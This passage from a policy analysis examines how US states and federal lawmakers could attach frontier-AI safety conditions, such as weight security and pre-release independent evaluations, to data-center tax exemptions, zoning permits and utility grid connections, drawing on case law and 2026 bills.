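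States also get chances to renegotiate. Illinois issues its certificates for five years at a time, even when the agreement promises a 20-year exemption. A company would probably argue that the state can't add terms at renewal because the longer agreement already settles them. The state has more leverage when the company wants to change the agreement. In 2025 Illinois amended five agreements, one of them to add an address for a planned campus expansion. The department could have asked for something in return if the legislature had given it the power to do so.

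New agreements are easier to handle, because the state can include a sentence requiring the company to comply with later safety amendments to the statute. The company may ask for a cap on the cost of complying with those amendments, and the state should probably agree, because lenders dislike open-ended commitments.

### Rules on uniform taxation

Many state constitutions require uniform taxation. In some states the rule covers only property taxes, so it would affect a property-tax abatement but not a sales-tax exemption. Illinois and Pennsylvania have broader rules. For taxes other than property taxes, the Illinois constitution requires that classes be reasonable, that everyone within a class be taxed uniformly, and that exemptions be reasonable. Illinois courts ask whether those who pay the tax really differ from those who don't, and whether that difference is reasonably related to the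 law's purpose.

An opponent could object that one cloud company would pay sales tax on its chips while another paid none on identical chips from the same seller, only because the first company's customer refused to let evaluators test a model. The state could answer that its exemption already makes distinctions like this. Two data centers with identical chips can owe different amounts because one created 20 jobs and the other created 19. It would help if the legislature explained in the law that training frontier models can create severe risks and that the state doesn't want to subsidize training without outside testing.

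A condition based on a developer's revenue would be legally riskier than one based on how much computing goes into a model, at least in Pennsylvania. In 2017 the state's supreme court found a cap on a corporate tax deduction unconstitutional as applied to the phone company Nextel. The cap let many small companies erase all their taxable income, while larger ones could erase only part of it. A safety condition that covered only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, the threshold California and New York use for their heaviest duties, might invite a similar challenge.

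### A model clause

The clause below restates the request for the one-gigawatt campus as language a legislature could add to its exemption statute. "Department" means the agency that issues the certificates.

> (a) For a data center with a power demand of 100 megawatts or more, a certificate of exemption covers computing equipment bought after [date] only while the certificate holder complies with this section.
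>
> (b) The holder shall meet the standard that the Department adopts by rule for protecting model weights at the data center. The holder shall report any theft or attempted theft of model weights to the Department within 72 hours.
>
> (c) The holder shall not supply computing for any part of a frontier model's training unless the model's developer has agreed in writing to:
>
> (1) give an evaluator approved by the Department full access to the model for at least 30 days before releasing it or putting it to substantial internal use; and
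>
> (2) before doing either, publish a response to any findings the evaluator delivers within those 30 days.
>
> (d) Each year, the holder shall file an independent auditor's report on whether the holder met the standard and whether each developer kept its agreement.
>
> (e) "Frontier model" means a model whose training uses more than 10^26 operations, wherever they take place.

*Computing equipment.* The clause does not affect the property company's exemption for building materials and cooling systems, so the property company can start construction before it has found a customer, as many do. The condition first applies when the cloud company buys chips, and by then the cloud company is more likely to know who will use them.

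The 100-megawatt threshold exempts small data centers that are unlikely to train frontier models. Minnesota's energy law uses the same figure to define a data center. A developer could avoid the clause by spreading training across several smaller sites, but it would lose some of the advantages of keeping its chips together.

*Adopts by rule.* Security standards change quickly, and the department can update a rule faster than the legislature can amend a statute. The legislature could instead refer to whatever version of an outside standard is current, but courts in some states object when a legislature adopts rules that someone else has yet to write.

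Because the clause covers "any part of the training," a developer can't escape it by finishing the training elsewhere. It also covers a developer that does only 1% of the training on the campus, which may seem excessive. The legislature could set a minimum share, but it would have to explain how to measure it. The clause doesn't cover companies that only run finished models there.

The phrase "within those 30 days" prevents the evaluator from blocking a release by taking too long. If the evaluator delivers nothing by then, the developer may go ahead. "Substantial internal use" is the vaguest phrase in the clause, and the department should define it, perhaps by the number of employees using the model or the amount of computing they use.

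The exemption lasts only while the certificate holder complies, so a company that breaks the rules loses it on its next purchase. That is a weak deterrent just after the company has bought a full set of chips, because it may not need more for years. The agreement would therefore also need repayment terms like Minnesota's.

### What Warner's bills would have needed

Senator Warner's two bills of July 2026, S.5054 on data-center taxes and S.5061 on access to frontier models, came close to such a condition at the federal level. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) lists the first under infrastructure and the second under national security.

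U.S. Senate bill S.5054, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, would stop companies from claiming *bonus depreciation*, the immediate deduction for new equipment, on equipment they install in an *AI data center*. The bill defines this as a facility that contains at least one graphics processor and uses at least 20% of its capacity, or perhaps its space, for AI, but it doesn't specify how to measure the 20%. Buildings with a Gold or Platinum certificate under LEED, a common green-building standard, would be exempt.

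On the one-gigawatt campus, the cloud company would own the chips and the property company would own the building. If the property company failed to earn the certificate, the cloud company would lose its deduction. So the bill would already make one company's taxes depend on another's conduct, as a safety condition would have to.

Under S.5061, the company that provides the model would have to give the National Security Agency the weights and the software needed to run them. The agency would share guidance, but the company wouldn't have to follow it or wait for the agency's tests to finish. A company that refused access could be fined at least $100,000 a day while the model remained available without the agency's guidance, according to King & Spalding.

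Congress could have linked the two by adding a second requirement to S.5054's exception. In addition to the data center having a LEED certificate, the developer of every frontier model trained there would need to have given the agency access. The addition would take only a few lines, but it would require several other changes.

The first problem is that the cloud company takes the deduction for the year it starts using the chips, when the model they will train may not exist yet. S.5061 also defines a frontier model by what it can do, which nobody can be sure of before training. Congress would therefore need a way to take the deduction back later. A definition based on computing, as in the model clause, would at least let the cloud company know in advance which customers could put its deduction at risk.

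The tax authorities would also need proof. The agency could send them a letter confirming that it had received the model but omitting the results, which would keep classified findings out of tax files. The cloud company would need its customer's written promise to provide access, because it couldn't hand over a model it didn't own.

The link could have made refusal much more expensive. At the minimum fine, a developer that refused access for a year would owe $36.5 million. If the equipment on a one-gigawatt campus costs about $39 billion, as Brookfield's plans for Paducah suggest, an immediate deduction could lower the cloud company's first-year federal tax by up to about $8 billion. Without the bonus, the company would eventually get the same deductions, so it would lose only the benefit of taking them early, but that loss could still be far larger than the fine.

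Even a linked bill would have had the main weakness of Biden's lease terms, because the developer could ignore what the agency found. It would also have left Warner less money to retrain workers. He wants to fund the retraining by limiting bonus depreciation, which Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson estimate in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. Under a linked bill, every data center that met the conditions would have reduced that amount.

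### When states end the exemption

A state can't attach a condition to a tax exemption it has abolished. Arizona's budget freezes its exemption through 2029 (Priest, 2026, *Data centers dominated 2026 session*). In Texas, legislators filed at least five repeal bills on the first day of filing for the 2027 session, and 23 of the 31 senators and senators-elect had signed on to one of them by that evening. The repeal bills have authors from both parties, so the next election won't end the threat of repeal.

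Some opponents object to subsidizing data centers at all. A white paper that Senator Ron Wyden released through the Senate Finance Committee (2026) argues that demand for data centers is so strong that federal tax incentives for building them are "unnecessary and wasteful." The AI Now Institute's *Repeal or Roll Back Federal Tax Incentives and Subsidies* calls for ending them. People who hold this view may see a safety condition as an excuse to keep paying rich companies.

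If the cloud company would build the campus anyway, the tax exemption brings the state little new investment. The state is mostly paying for the safety terms, perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars, when a law could require the same testing without the exemption. The condition makes more sense where the legislature will keep the exemption regardless, because the state then gets something more for money it was already giving up.

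A pause is more promising than a repeal, because a state that restarts its exemption has to decide on new terms. Illinois's governor wants rules for data centers in place before the state restarts its exemption. His proposals cover electricity, water, air quality and openness with local communities, but not AI models. Advocates could try to add a safety clause, but the negotiators may not welcome another subject. The main bill is already 638 pages long. After talks broke down in the fall, the House sponsor said "everything" remained unresolved, according to CBS News' *Data center inaction*.

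Attempts to add conditions can also fail, or the conditions can effectively repeal the incentive. In 2025 Virginia's legislature rejected a bill that would have required companies to pay service contractors the prevailing wage to qualify for the exemption, according to McGuireWoods' *2025 Data Center Policy Report* (2025). The next year, the House proposed keeping the exemption with clean-energy requirements, while the Senate proposed ending it early, according to Mountain Media News' *Senators propose phasing out data center tax credit, House budget keeps it*. DLA Piper's *Virginia General Assembly proposes to eliminate sales and use tax exemption* (2026) warned data-center companies that both plans would seriously weaken the exemption or effectively end it. A safety condition that companies regard as impossible to meet would have the same effect.

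The threat of repeal could help a state attach safety terms to exemptions it has already granted. Two of the Texas bills differ on the 138 facilities that already have certificates. HB 167 would let them keep the exemption until it expires, while the senator who filed SB 293 says her bill would end it at once. A compromise could let those facilities keep the exemption only if they accept new terms, including safety terms. A company that would refuse such terms today might accept them to avoid losing the exemption.

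Advocates can propose the condition while staying neutral on the exemption, by asking for an amendment that applies only if the exemption survives. Opponents of subsidies could then support the amendment and still vote for repeal.

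## Attaching the condition to permits and zoning approvals

A builder can give up a tax exemption and still build, but it can't build without permits. Permits therefore give officials a lot of leverage, and courts limit what officials can demand in return for them. A town could probably require fences, guards and controlled entrances at the one-gigawatt campus, but it probably couldn't make the permit depend on how the AI developer tests its models. It would need a new state law or a voluntary agreement with the builder to do that.

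### Permits that officials have to grant

If the zoning ordinance allows data centers in an industrial district, local officials must approve any data-center plan that meets the listed standards, such as those on height, drainage and noise. Planners say such a project is built *by right*.

Van Buren Township, Michigan, recently decided on a one-gigawatt campus under such rules. The builder, Panattoni, had a nondisclosure agreement with the township that kept its customer's name private. Its lawyer told the planning commission in February 2026 that state law required approval, according to the Belleville Area Independent's *VBT planners approve first step for data center on 5-2 vote*. The customer turned out to be Google. In October the commission approved the final plan 5 to 1. The site already had industrial zoning, and the commission had to approve any project that fit the guidelines, according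 to WVPE's *Google wins zoning approval for huge data center near Detroit airport* (2026). Before the vote, Commissioner Jeffrey Jahr said the commission had no legal scope to comment on the moral or social applications of AI, the Belleville Area Independent's *Project Cannoli data center gets the go-ahead during Oct. 14 planning meeting* reports. The commission would presumably have given the same answer to an advocate who asked for a testing term.

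The township did get other things. In February the commission directed the township board to approve a separate agreement with the builder on matters such as long-term noise monitoring. Google also agreed to give the township and Wayne County $15 million each. Both governments had agreed to a $125 million tax break, which they could have refused. The county executive vetoed it, but other county officials overrode him.

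A *conditional use permit*, which some places call a special permit, gives officials more discretion to judge whether a project suits its site and to attach conditions to their approval. The AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions* recommends that local governments create one specifically for data centers, and notes that officials can revoke it if the owner breaks the conditions at any time in the property's life. Liberty Township, Ohio, considered a similar change that would let trustees decide on each data center separately and impose conditions, as Knobel reports in *Liberty Township Zoning Commission advances data center restrictions to trustees*. A town has to make such a change early, because a builder stays under the old rules once it has filed a complete application, received a permit or begun construction, depending on the state.

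A state legislature can give officials some discretion over data-center approvals in every town at once. California's SB 887, which the governor signed in September 2026, requires environmental review of every data-center project. That gives officials some discretion even where zoning allows data centers by right, according to Mondaq's *California’s Governor Signs Nation’s “Most Comprehensive” Data Center Laws*.

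A legislature can also add to the standards for by-right projects. Under AB 2469, which the governor signed, California's cities and counties can't issue any construction permit for a new data center until the builder assesses the water supply, discloses its expected water use and agrees to pay for new water infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *California Links Data Center Permitting And Licensing To New Water Use Disclosure*. A state could require a certified security plan in the same way, and a town would only have to check that the builder had filed the certificate.

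SB 887 also lets the governor certify a data center that meets demanding terms on energy, water, labor and community benefits. Courts then handle environmental lawsuits against the certified project faster. A builder that dislikes the terms can apply in the usual way. An AI safety condition would fit better in this certification than in an ordinary permit, because the state would be offering something extra in return.

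AB 1577, another law in the California package, requires energy reports from whoever oversees the whole facility day to day, regardless of who rents space or equipment there, according to Mondaq's *Governor Signs Seven Data Center Bills*. A safety law would need to define the responsible party differently, because this definition would miss an AI developer that only rents space or equipment.

### The constitutional test for permit conditions

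The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, so a town that wants a strip of someone's land for a path has to buy the strip. Without a further limit, the town could avoid paying by refusing to let the owner build a garage until the owner gave the strip away. Between 1987 and 2024, the Supreme Court decided four cases that restrict this kind of bargaining.

In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to replace a small beach house with a bigger one. The commission agreed on the condition that they let the public walk across their beach, arguing that a bigger house would block the view of the ocean from the road. The Supreme Court rejected the condition because letting people walk along the beach behind the house would not help people on the road see the ocean. It held that a condition needs an "essential nexus" with the harm that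 would justify refusing the permit.

*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) concerned how much a city can demand in return for a permit. Florence Dolan wanted to enlarge her plumbing store in Oregon, and the city demanded land beside a creek and a strip for a bicycle path. The Court accepted that a bigger store could worsen flooding and traffic, but found that the city hadn't shown that these effects justified its demands. It required "rough proportionality", which means that a city must look at the individual project and show that the demand matches the project's effects in both kind and size, though it doesn't need a precise calculation.

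In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), a Florida agency denied a permit after a landowner refused either to build on less of his land or to pay for work on wetlands miles away. The Court held that the test covers demands for money as well as land, and that an owner can use it after refusing the demand and losing the permit.

*Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024) involved a traffic fee of about $23,000, set by a general schedule, that a California county charged a man who wanted to put a prefabricated house on his land. California's courts had exempted fees set by legislation from the test. The Supreme Court rejected that exemption, so a county can't avoid the test simply by putting its demands in an ordinance. The Court left open whether a fee for a whole class of projects has to match each project's effects as closely as a one-off demand does.

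The test applies only when the government demands property, such as land, a right to cross land, or money. Courts are far more lenient toward ordinary restrictions on what owners do with their land, such as a limit on noise at night. In 2015 California's supreme court treated San Jose's affordable-housing rule as an ordinary restriction, even though the rule made builders sell some homes below the market price.

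A duty to have models tested also looks more like an ordinary restriction, since the AI developer gives the county neither land nor money. But the developer could argue that the county is demanding its model weights. Weights are a trade secret, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the Constitution can protect trade secrets as property. Drafters can weaken this argument by having evaluators work on the developer's computers under a confidentiality agreement, so that no copy of the weights leaves the developer's control.

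If a court did apply the test, the county could make a reasonable case for a nexus. The danger comes from the model, and the condition requires someone to check that model, a much closer fit than in *Nollan*. The county would have more trouble showing that the campus causes the danger, because the developer could train the same model in another state and the county's residents would be just as exposed to it. The county also has no accepted way to measure its share of a worldwide risk, so it would struggle to show rough proportionality.

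Requiring a payment would be even riskier. If the county demanded $10 million for AI safety research, *Koontz* would clearly apply, and the county would have to show how that sum relates to the effects of one campus.

### Zoning covers the use of land, not the user

State law is probably a bigger obstacle to an evaluation term. Towns and counties get their zoning power from the state, and courts in many states hold that zoning governs how land is used, not who uses it. New York's highest court stated the rule in *St. Onge v. Donovan* (1988). The town of Colonie had allowed the owners of a house to use it as a real estate office, on condition that the permission end when they sold. The court rejected the condition because it concerned the owner and not the use of the land; a new owner running the same office would have affected the neighbors in the same way.

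The court also explained that a zoning board's conditions must relate directly to the proposed use and aim to reduce its effects on the surrounding area. Fences, screening and limits on noise and lighting qualify. A board can't regulate the details of how an enterprise operates.

Suppose the one-gigawatt campus were in a New York town that required a special permit for data centers, and the town wanted a physical-security term and a model-evaluation term.

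The town could defend the physical-security term. A campus with large tanks of diesel and equipment worth billions of dollars could attract intruders, and the local police and fire departments would have to respond. Fences, guards and controlled entrances reduce that danger, whoever uses the buildings. The town takes no property by requiring them, and if a court still applied the constitutional test, the town could point to a local problem and a remedy that fits it. Rules on network design and staff screening would be harder to defend. A hacker in another country could copy the model weights without anyone in town noticing, so those rules look more like regulation of the details of the business.

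The evaluation term would probably fail, because the campus would make the same noise and use the same water and electricity whether or not anyone had tested the model. Two AI developers could run identical equipment in the same building, and the permit would treat them differently based on how they prepare a product for release.

An advocate could reply that local governments do regulate dangerous work inside ordinary-looking buildings. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, set safety rules for genetic engineering at Harvard and MIT. But the city used its public-health powers, not zoning, and it feared organisms would escape into the neighborhood. A dangerous AI model poses no such special risk to people who live near the data center.

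The rule in *St. Onge* limits zoning boards, not the legislature. A state could give towns wider powers over data centers or put the safety term in a state permit.

### New York's two powers

New York is an obvious place to try adding a safety term to a state permit, because the state is reviewing its permits for large data centers and also oversees frontier AI developers under the RAISE Act.

On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, and the state's environmental department stopped processing discretionary permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more, unless it had already judged the application complete. The pause can affect wetlands, air, water and stormwater approvals, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). According to the National Law Review, it excludes facilities used mainly for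 research or medical care and does not cover local permits. A town can therefore approve a campus that still can't get its state permits.

The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service finishes a statewide environmental study. Hochul's office expects the study to take up to a year, according to EIN Presswire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, but the National Law Review notes that the order sets no firm deadline. Much construction may depend on the outcome. The order cites nearly 12 gigawatts of requests in the state's grid-connection queue, more than 8 of which were added in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). But New York has not yet attracted the largest data centers, according to AP's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026).

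The legislature had already passed a stricter bill on June 4, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). It would pause state permits for new data centers of 20 megawatts or more for a year (Davis Polk, *New York State enacts data center moratorium*, 2026). It would also set permanent rules, including special electricity and water rates, 90% renewable energy by 2040, community benefits paid for by the builder, and requirements for American-made components (BTPM, *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation*, 2026).

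As of November 23, 2026, Hochul had not acted on the bill and had until the end of the year to sign or veto it (WXXI News, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, 2026). She can also request amendments (WXXI News, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). Negotiations over amendments would be a chance to propose a safety clause, since the bill already goes beyond environmental protection by regulating where a data center's components come from.

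So far, New York has kept its power over data-center permits separate from its power over AI developers. The governor's announcement of the pause, published by EIN Presswire, also describes the state's new AI oversight office but does not connect the two. Spangler reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) that the office will register large AI developers and receive their assessments of catastrophic risks every quarter. It will therefore know a lot about the companies that might train models at a New York data center.

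Hochul probably couldn't join the two powers with another executive order. The environmental department has only the authority the legislature gave it, over things like air, water and land. New York's highest court enforced such a limit in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), striking down smoking restrictions that a state health council had adopted without clear authority from the legislature. If the department refused an air permit because an AI developer had not filed a risk assessment, the builder would have a good case against the refusal. The statewide study wouldn't help the state much either, because it covers energy, water, air quality, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities.

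The legislature could join them in a few sentences. It could bar the department from issuing or renewing a permit for a large data center until the operator names every company training frontier models there and the AI office confirms that each one is complying with the RAISE Act. The department's staff wouldn't have to judge any models. This would give AI developers another reason to obey the RAISE Act, and the legislature could then add a new duty, such as a month of access for evaluators.

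Many builders will have no customer yet when they first apply, so permit renewals would matter most. Federal law limits operating permits for major sources of air pollution to five years, and a one-gigawatt campus with its own gas turbines would probably need such a permit. The state could check the AI developers at each renewal. But officials might hesitate to shut down a working campus's power supply, especially if hospitals and banks also used its computers, so a ban on expansion would be a more believable threat.

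### What New York suggests that towns ask for

Executive Order 62 also required Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, to write a guide for towns that negotiate with builders. In its July draft of the guide, called the Community Investment Framework, the agency suggested $1 million in community investment per megawatt of demand. Host communities usually receive far less, according to Hodgson Russ' *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline*. The final version of September 15 is voluntary and keeps the same figure, according to Infobae's *Nueva York fija en USD 1 millón por megavatio la inversión comunitaria* (2026).

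On that formula, the contribution for the one-gigawatt campus would be $1 billion, or 50 times what the companies in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, pledged. The money could go to roads, housing, schools or childcare, according to WKBW's *Gov. Hochul introduces 'Community Investment Framework' for AI data centers*. The framework also suggests prevailing wages for construction workers, commitments on noise and water, narrower nondisclosure agreements and annual reports to the community. It advises towns to plan for when the data center leaves, according to Tom's Hardware's *New York State recommends demanding AI data centers pay $1 million*. None of these accounts mentions a term on AI models.

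A town that made the full $1 billion a condition of its permit would have to defend it under *Koontz*. Google's campus in Van Buren Township, which has the same power demand, will have 50 to 200 employees on site. A town would struggle to show that so few people create a $1 billion need for housing and childcare. A payment that the builder accepts in negotiations is much safer.

AI safety advocates could have tried to influence the framework during the public comment period. The Building Decarbonization Coalition's *Data Center Community Investment Fund Framework* (2026), a letter that 46 other organizations signed, asked the agency to list heat pumps, batteries and rooftop solar among the eligible investments. A similar letter could have proposed optional language on site security and on naming the AI developers that use a campus. Towns can still add such language because the framework lets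 them adapt it.

### Plymouth Township's 43 demands

Plymouth Township, near Philadelphia, shows how a builder can fight a long list of demands. Brian O'Neill wants to turn ten buildings of a closed steel mill into a data center. The township drew up 43 demands for the project, according to Tom's Hardware. WHYY's *Plymouth Township pushes back against proposed Conshohocken data center* reports that, according to council members, O'Neill rejected the township's criteria for reducing the data center's effects and then challenged the validity of its zoning ordinance.

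Tom's Hardware says O'Neill also canceled his application and filed a new one. WHYY, the local public broadcaster, attributes the withdrawal to a legal technicality a year earlier.

Challenging an ordinance can be especially useful to a builder in Pennsylvania, where courts generally require a municipality to allow every lawful land use somewhere. If a builder proves that an ordinance unlawfully excludes data centers, a court can order the municipality to allow the project. A town that demands too much could therefore lose some of its control over ordinary matters like noise. O'Neill says Plymouth's ordinance creates roadblocks to development, but the details of his challenge were not public when WHYY reported it.

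O'Neill also needs a *special exception*, because the township doesn't allow data centers outright. In Pennsylvania, if the builder meets the ordinance's standards, the zoning board generally has to approve the project unless opponents prove that it would do unusual harm. The board can still attach reasonable conditions.

The board conducted its hearing like a court, according to FOX 29's *Plymouth Township data center plan draws neighbor concerns over noise, emissions*. O'Neill's side presented evidence, and people who expected the project to affect them directly could apply to become parties, with a right to appeal. The board accepted some residents and businesses and turned down others. Neighbors worried about generator fumes, noise, and gas turbines near a playground and a school bus stop. An AI safety organization from another city would have trouble becoming a party, because a dangerous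 model threatens its members no more than anyone else. It would need to work with residents who qualify.

A 44th demand, on model evaluation, would have been easy for O'Neill to attack, and it isn't clear which AI developer, if any, it would have bound. One resident asked FOX 29 whether O'Neill would keep any of his commitments once he had approval. The same doubt would apply to a safety condition, and neighbors would find it much harder to notice a skipped evaluation than a noisy generator.

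### Terms that a builder accepts by contract

A town can sometimes negotiate terms that it couldn't require in a permit. A *development agreement* is a contract between a local government and a builder. In California and some other states, the government can promise not to change its land-use rules for the project for several years, and the builder can offer things the government has no power to demand. The promise is valuable to the builder while voters and legislators keep changing the rules on data centers.

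Courts are less willing to release a builder from terms it agreed to. In 1991, a federal appeals court held that a builder at Lake Tahoe couldn't use *Nollan* to avoid obligations in a settlement it had signed. But the agreement must be voluntary. If officials threaten to withhold a permit the builder is entitled to, a court could treat the agreement as a permit condition. Courts in some states also strike down deals in which a town bargains away its zoning power.

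The government can also offer money. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, Google agreed to pay roughly $350,000 to $400,000 a year per building into a community fund, and the data-center company QTS agreed to pay up to $18 million over 18 to 20 years. Both receive 20-year property-tax exemptions of about 70% if they meet targets for jobs and investment, according to the *Comprehensive Plan on Data Centers* by NJEDA, a New Jersey state agency. A safety condition could be added to those targets and apply for the same 20 years.

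A *community benefits agreement* is traditionally a contract between a builder and local residents' groups, though a local government may also sign. If only private parties sign and no official forces them to, the constitutional limits on permit conditions don't apply. In exchange for the builder's commitments, the residents usually offer to support the project or drop a lawsuit. An AI safety organization could sign alongside them and get its own right to enforce the safety terms.

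Such terms can be tied to the stages of a project, as the payments in Lancaster's agreement are. The companies pay $2.5 million into each of two funds when they arrange construction financing, and again within 30 days of starting operations, according to the City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement*. At the one-gigawatt campus, the builder could promise to meet the physical-security standard before each building opens. It could also promise to lease only to a cloud company that requires its AI developers to accept evaluations, so that it could sign before finding a customer.

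The AI Now Institute considers these agreements much weaker than legislation because they cover one project at a time and a few residents may bargain away other people's leverage without asking them. The objection is stronger for a safety term, which mostly benefits people elsewhere. An AI safety organization could offer something in return, such as paying for the lawyers and engineers who negotiate the whole agreement, including its terms on noise and water.

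## Attaching the condition to grid connection

The builder of the one-gigawatt campus may wait years for electricity, so a government that could shorten or lengthen the wait would have considerable leverage. But utility regulators can generally pursue only the purposes set by their statutes, mainly reliable power at fair prices. They could probably require the campus to protect its power controls from hackers and limit sudden swings in its demand. They would almost certainly need a new law to require tests of the AI models.

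### From application to first power

The builder first asks the local utility for a gigawatt of power, says when it wants service, shows that it controls the land and pays a deposit. Some builders ask several utilities to power the same project, so regulators increasingly demand more money and evidence as an application moves forward.

The utility's engineers then add the campus to a computer model of the grid to check whether lines would overload, voltage would drop and power plants could keep up on the hottest and coldest days. The study produces a list of upgrades, such as a substation or a new transmission line, and an estimate of their cost. Studies often take about nine months under some grid operators, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* (2026).

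The utility will want a promise of payment before it builds the upgrades, so the customer signs a service contract or agrees to take power under the utility's published tariff. The terms cover how much power the campus may draw, for how long, and what it owes if it uses less or closes early. Once the upgrades are finished, the utility tests the equipment and switches on the power, a step called *energization*. Demand then grows as the chips arrive. DTE Electric, a Michigan utility, expects Google's campus in Van Buren Township to start taking power in December 2027 and reach full demand a year later, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan regulators OK DTE contracts for Google data center* (2026).

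The service contract is the natural place for a safety condition, because it lasts for decades and already contains promises about how the customer will behave. Most large utilities are private companies, so a state would have to act through its utility commission, which could refuse to approve a contract or tariff that lacked the condition. Cities that own their utilities could negotiate directly. Memphis, for example, owns the utility that serves xAI's first large data center.

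### State commissions, FERC and docket RM26-4

State commissions regulate retail sales of electricity, including the contract between a utility and a data center. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales. A gigawatt campus involves both, because the utility often needs extra transmission service from the regional grid to supply it.

In October 2025 the Energy Secretary asked FERC to take over more of the process. In his proposal, which became docket RM26-4, he argued that FERC had jurisdiction over connecting large users directly to the interstate transmission system, and he suggested rules for users of 20 megawatts or more. State regulators objected. After receiving more than 3,500 pages of comments, FERC announced a narrower step on June 18, 2026. It ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or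 change their tariffs, and did not write a national rule.

FERC's orders cover users of at least 50 megawatts. They call for studies to take no more than 60 to 90 days, and for agreements that keep other customers from paying for upgrades if a data center never opens. FERC claimed exclusive authority over how grid operators study and provide transmission service for these users. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC orders regional grid operators to justify or reform tariff provisions* (2026), it left the states authority over the terms of retail sales, who may make those sales, and the siting and construction of the data center.

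FERC kept RM26-4 open, partly so it could act later in regions without one of the six operators (McGuireWoods, *FERC Issues Section 206 Show Cause Orders*, 2026). So the docket has produced six separate proceedings but no general rule. Grid operators filed their proposals on November 16 (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). PJM, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest and the East, proposed to study large users and new power plants together in a single one-year review. FERC still has to rule on the filings.

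Two other decisions suggest that a regional grid operator is the wrong place to seek a safety condition. In March 2026, FERC rejected a complaint from PJM's independent monitor, which had asked it to find that PJM could deny transmission service to large users it couldn't reliably supply (RTO Insider, 2026, *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads*). In October, FERC rejected PJM's plan to cut off new large users first if they hadn't arranged matching generation, because it thought the plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). If PJM can't refuse a data center for lack of power, it is unlikely to be able to refuse one over an untested AI model.

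State commissions have more freedom to set conditions. FERC commissioner David Rosner said that states should decide which customers lose power first, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* (2026). Michigan had already decided this for one campus. But a state commission must also stay within the powers its legislature gave it.

### NAACP v. Federal Power Commission

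The best-known case on those limits concerns racial discrimination. In 1972 the NAACP and other organizations asked the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, to require equal employment opportunity at the electricity and gas companies it regulated. Their proposed rule would have required the companies to adopt affirmative action programs and allowed people who believed they had suffered discrimination to complain to the commission. The commission refused, saying that it regulated the economics of energy and saw no "necessary nexus" between that work and hiring.

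An appeals court agreed that the commission couldn't supervise hiring in detail, but held that it could consider evidence of discrimination when it set rates or granted licenses. Both sides appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court, which decided the case as *NAACP v. FPC* (1976). Justice Potter Stewart wrote that, clearly, ending discrimination was an important national goal and Congress could have told the commission to pursue it, so the only question was whether Congress had done so.

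The NAACP relied partly on the phrase "public interest," which appears throughout the Federal Power Act and the Natural Gas Act. It argued that the commission could require an end to discrimination because ending it is in the public interest. The Court disagreed because, as Stewart wrote, those words in a regulatory statute are "not a broad license to promote the general public welfare." Their meaning depends on the statute's purposes, and the main purpose of these two acts was plentiful energy at reasonable prices. Nothing in the acts or their history suggested that Congress also meant to address employment discrimination.

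The NAACP's other argument partly succeeded. The acts required "just and reasonable" rates, so the commission had to keep companies from charging customers for illegal or unnecessary costs. If a company refuses to promote a Black worker and a court later awards him back pay, the company has paid twice for the same work, and the commission should stop it from recovering the second payment through its rates.

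That narrow exception covers costs that demonstrably result from discrimination. The Court's examples were amounts that a court or responsible agency had already determined. The appeals court had suggested a longer list, which included the cost of boycotts and of inefficiency among demoralized workers. Justice Lewis Powell wrote separately that nobody could calculate those costs without speculating.

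All eight justices who took part agreed on the result. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote separately to add that Congress had already given responsibility for job discrimination to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and that a second regulator of the same subject would invite conflict between agencies.

An AI safety condition would face a stronger form of the same objection. The NAACP wanted the commission to regulate companies already under its authority, but an AI developer is usually not a utility, and at the one-gigawatt campus it isn't even the utility's customer.

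The case interprets federal statutes, so it doesn't bind a state commission that applies state law, and some state statutes are broader. But courts generally read a state agency's powers in light of its statute too, and a commission that cited "the public interest" to demand model evaluations would be making much the same argument as the NAACP did.

The Court did accept that energy statutes can have secondary purposes, such as conservation, environmental protection and antitrust. In 1973, for instance, it had held that the commission generally had to consider effects on competition before it let a utility issue securities. In the 1976 opinion, the Court also noted that the Federal Communications Commission could regulate hiring at broadcasters, because its statute required programming that reflected the tastes and views of minority groups. A regulator can therefore regulate conduct far from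 its usual work if that conduct affects something its statute covers. Advocates of a safety condition would have to find such a connection or persuade a legislature to create one.

### The duty to serve and equal treatment

Utilities also have a duty to serve. Because customers can't go to a competitor, a monopoly utility must generally supply anyone in its area who pays and follows its rules. Dan Scripps, who chairs the Michigan Public Service Commission, cited the utility's "obligation to serve this customer under Michigan law" when he defended the approval of power contracts for an OpenAI and Oracle campus, according to the commission. The duty is not absolute, and a utility can make a large customer wait for upgrades and pay for them. But an AI developer's refusal to let evaluators test a model doesn't make the campus harder to supply.

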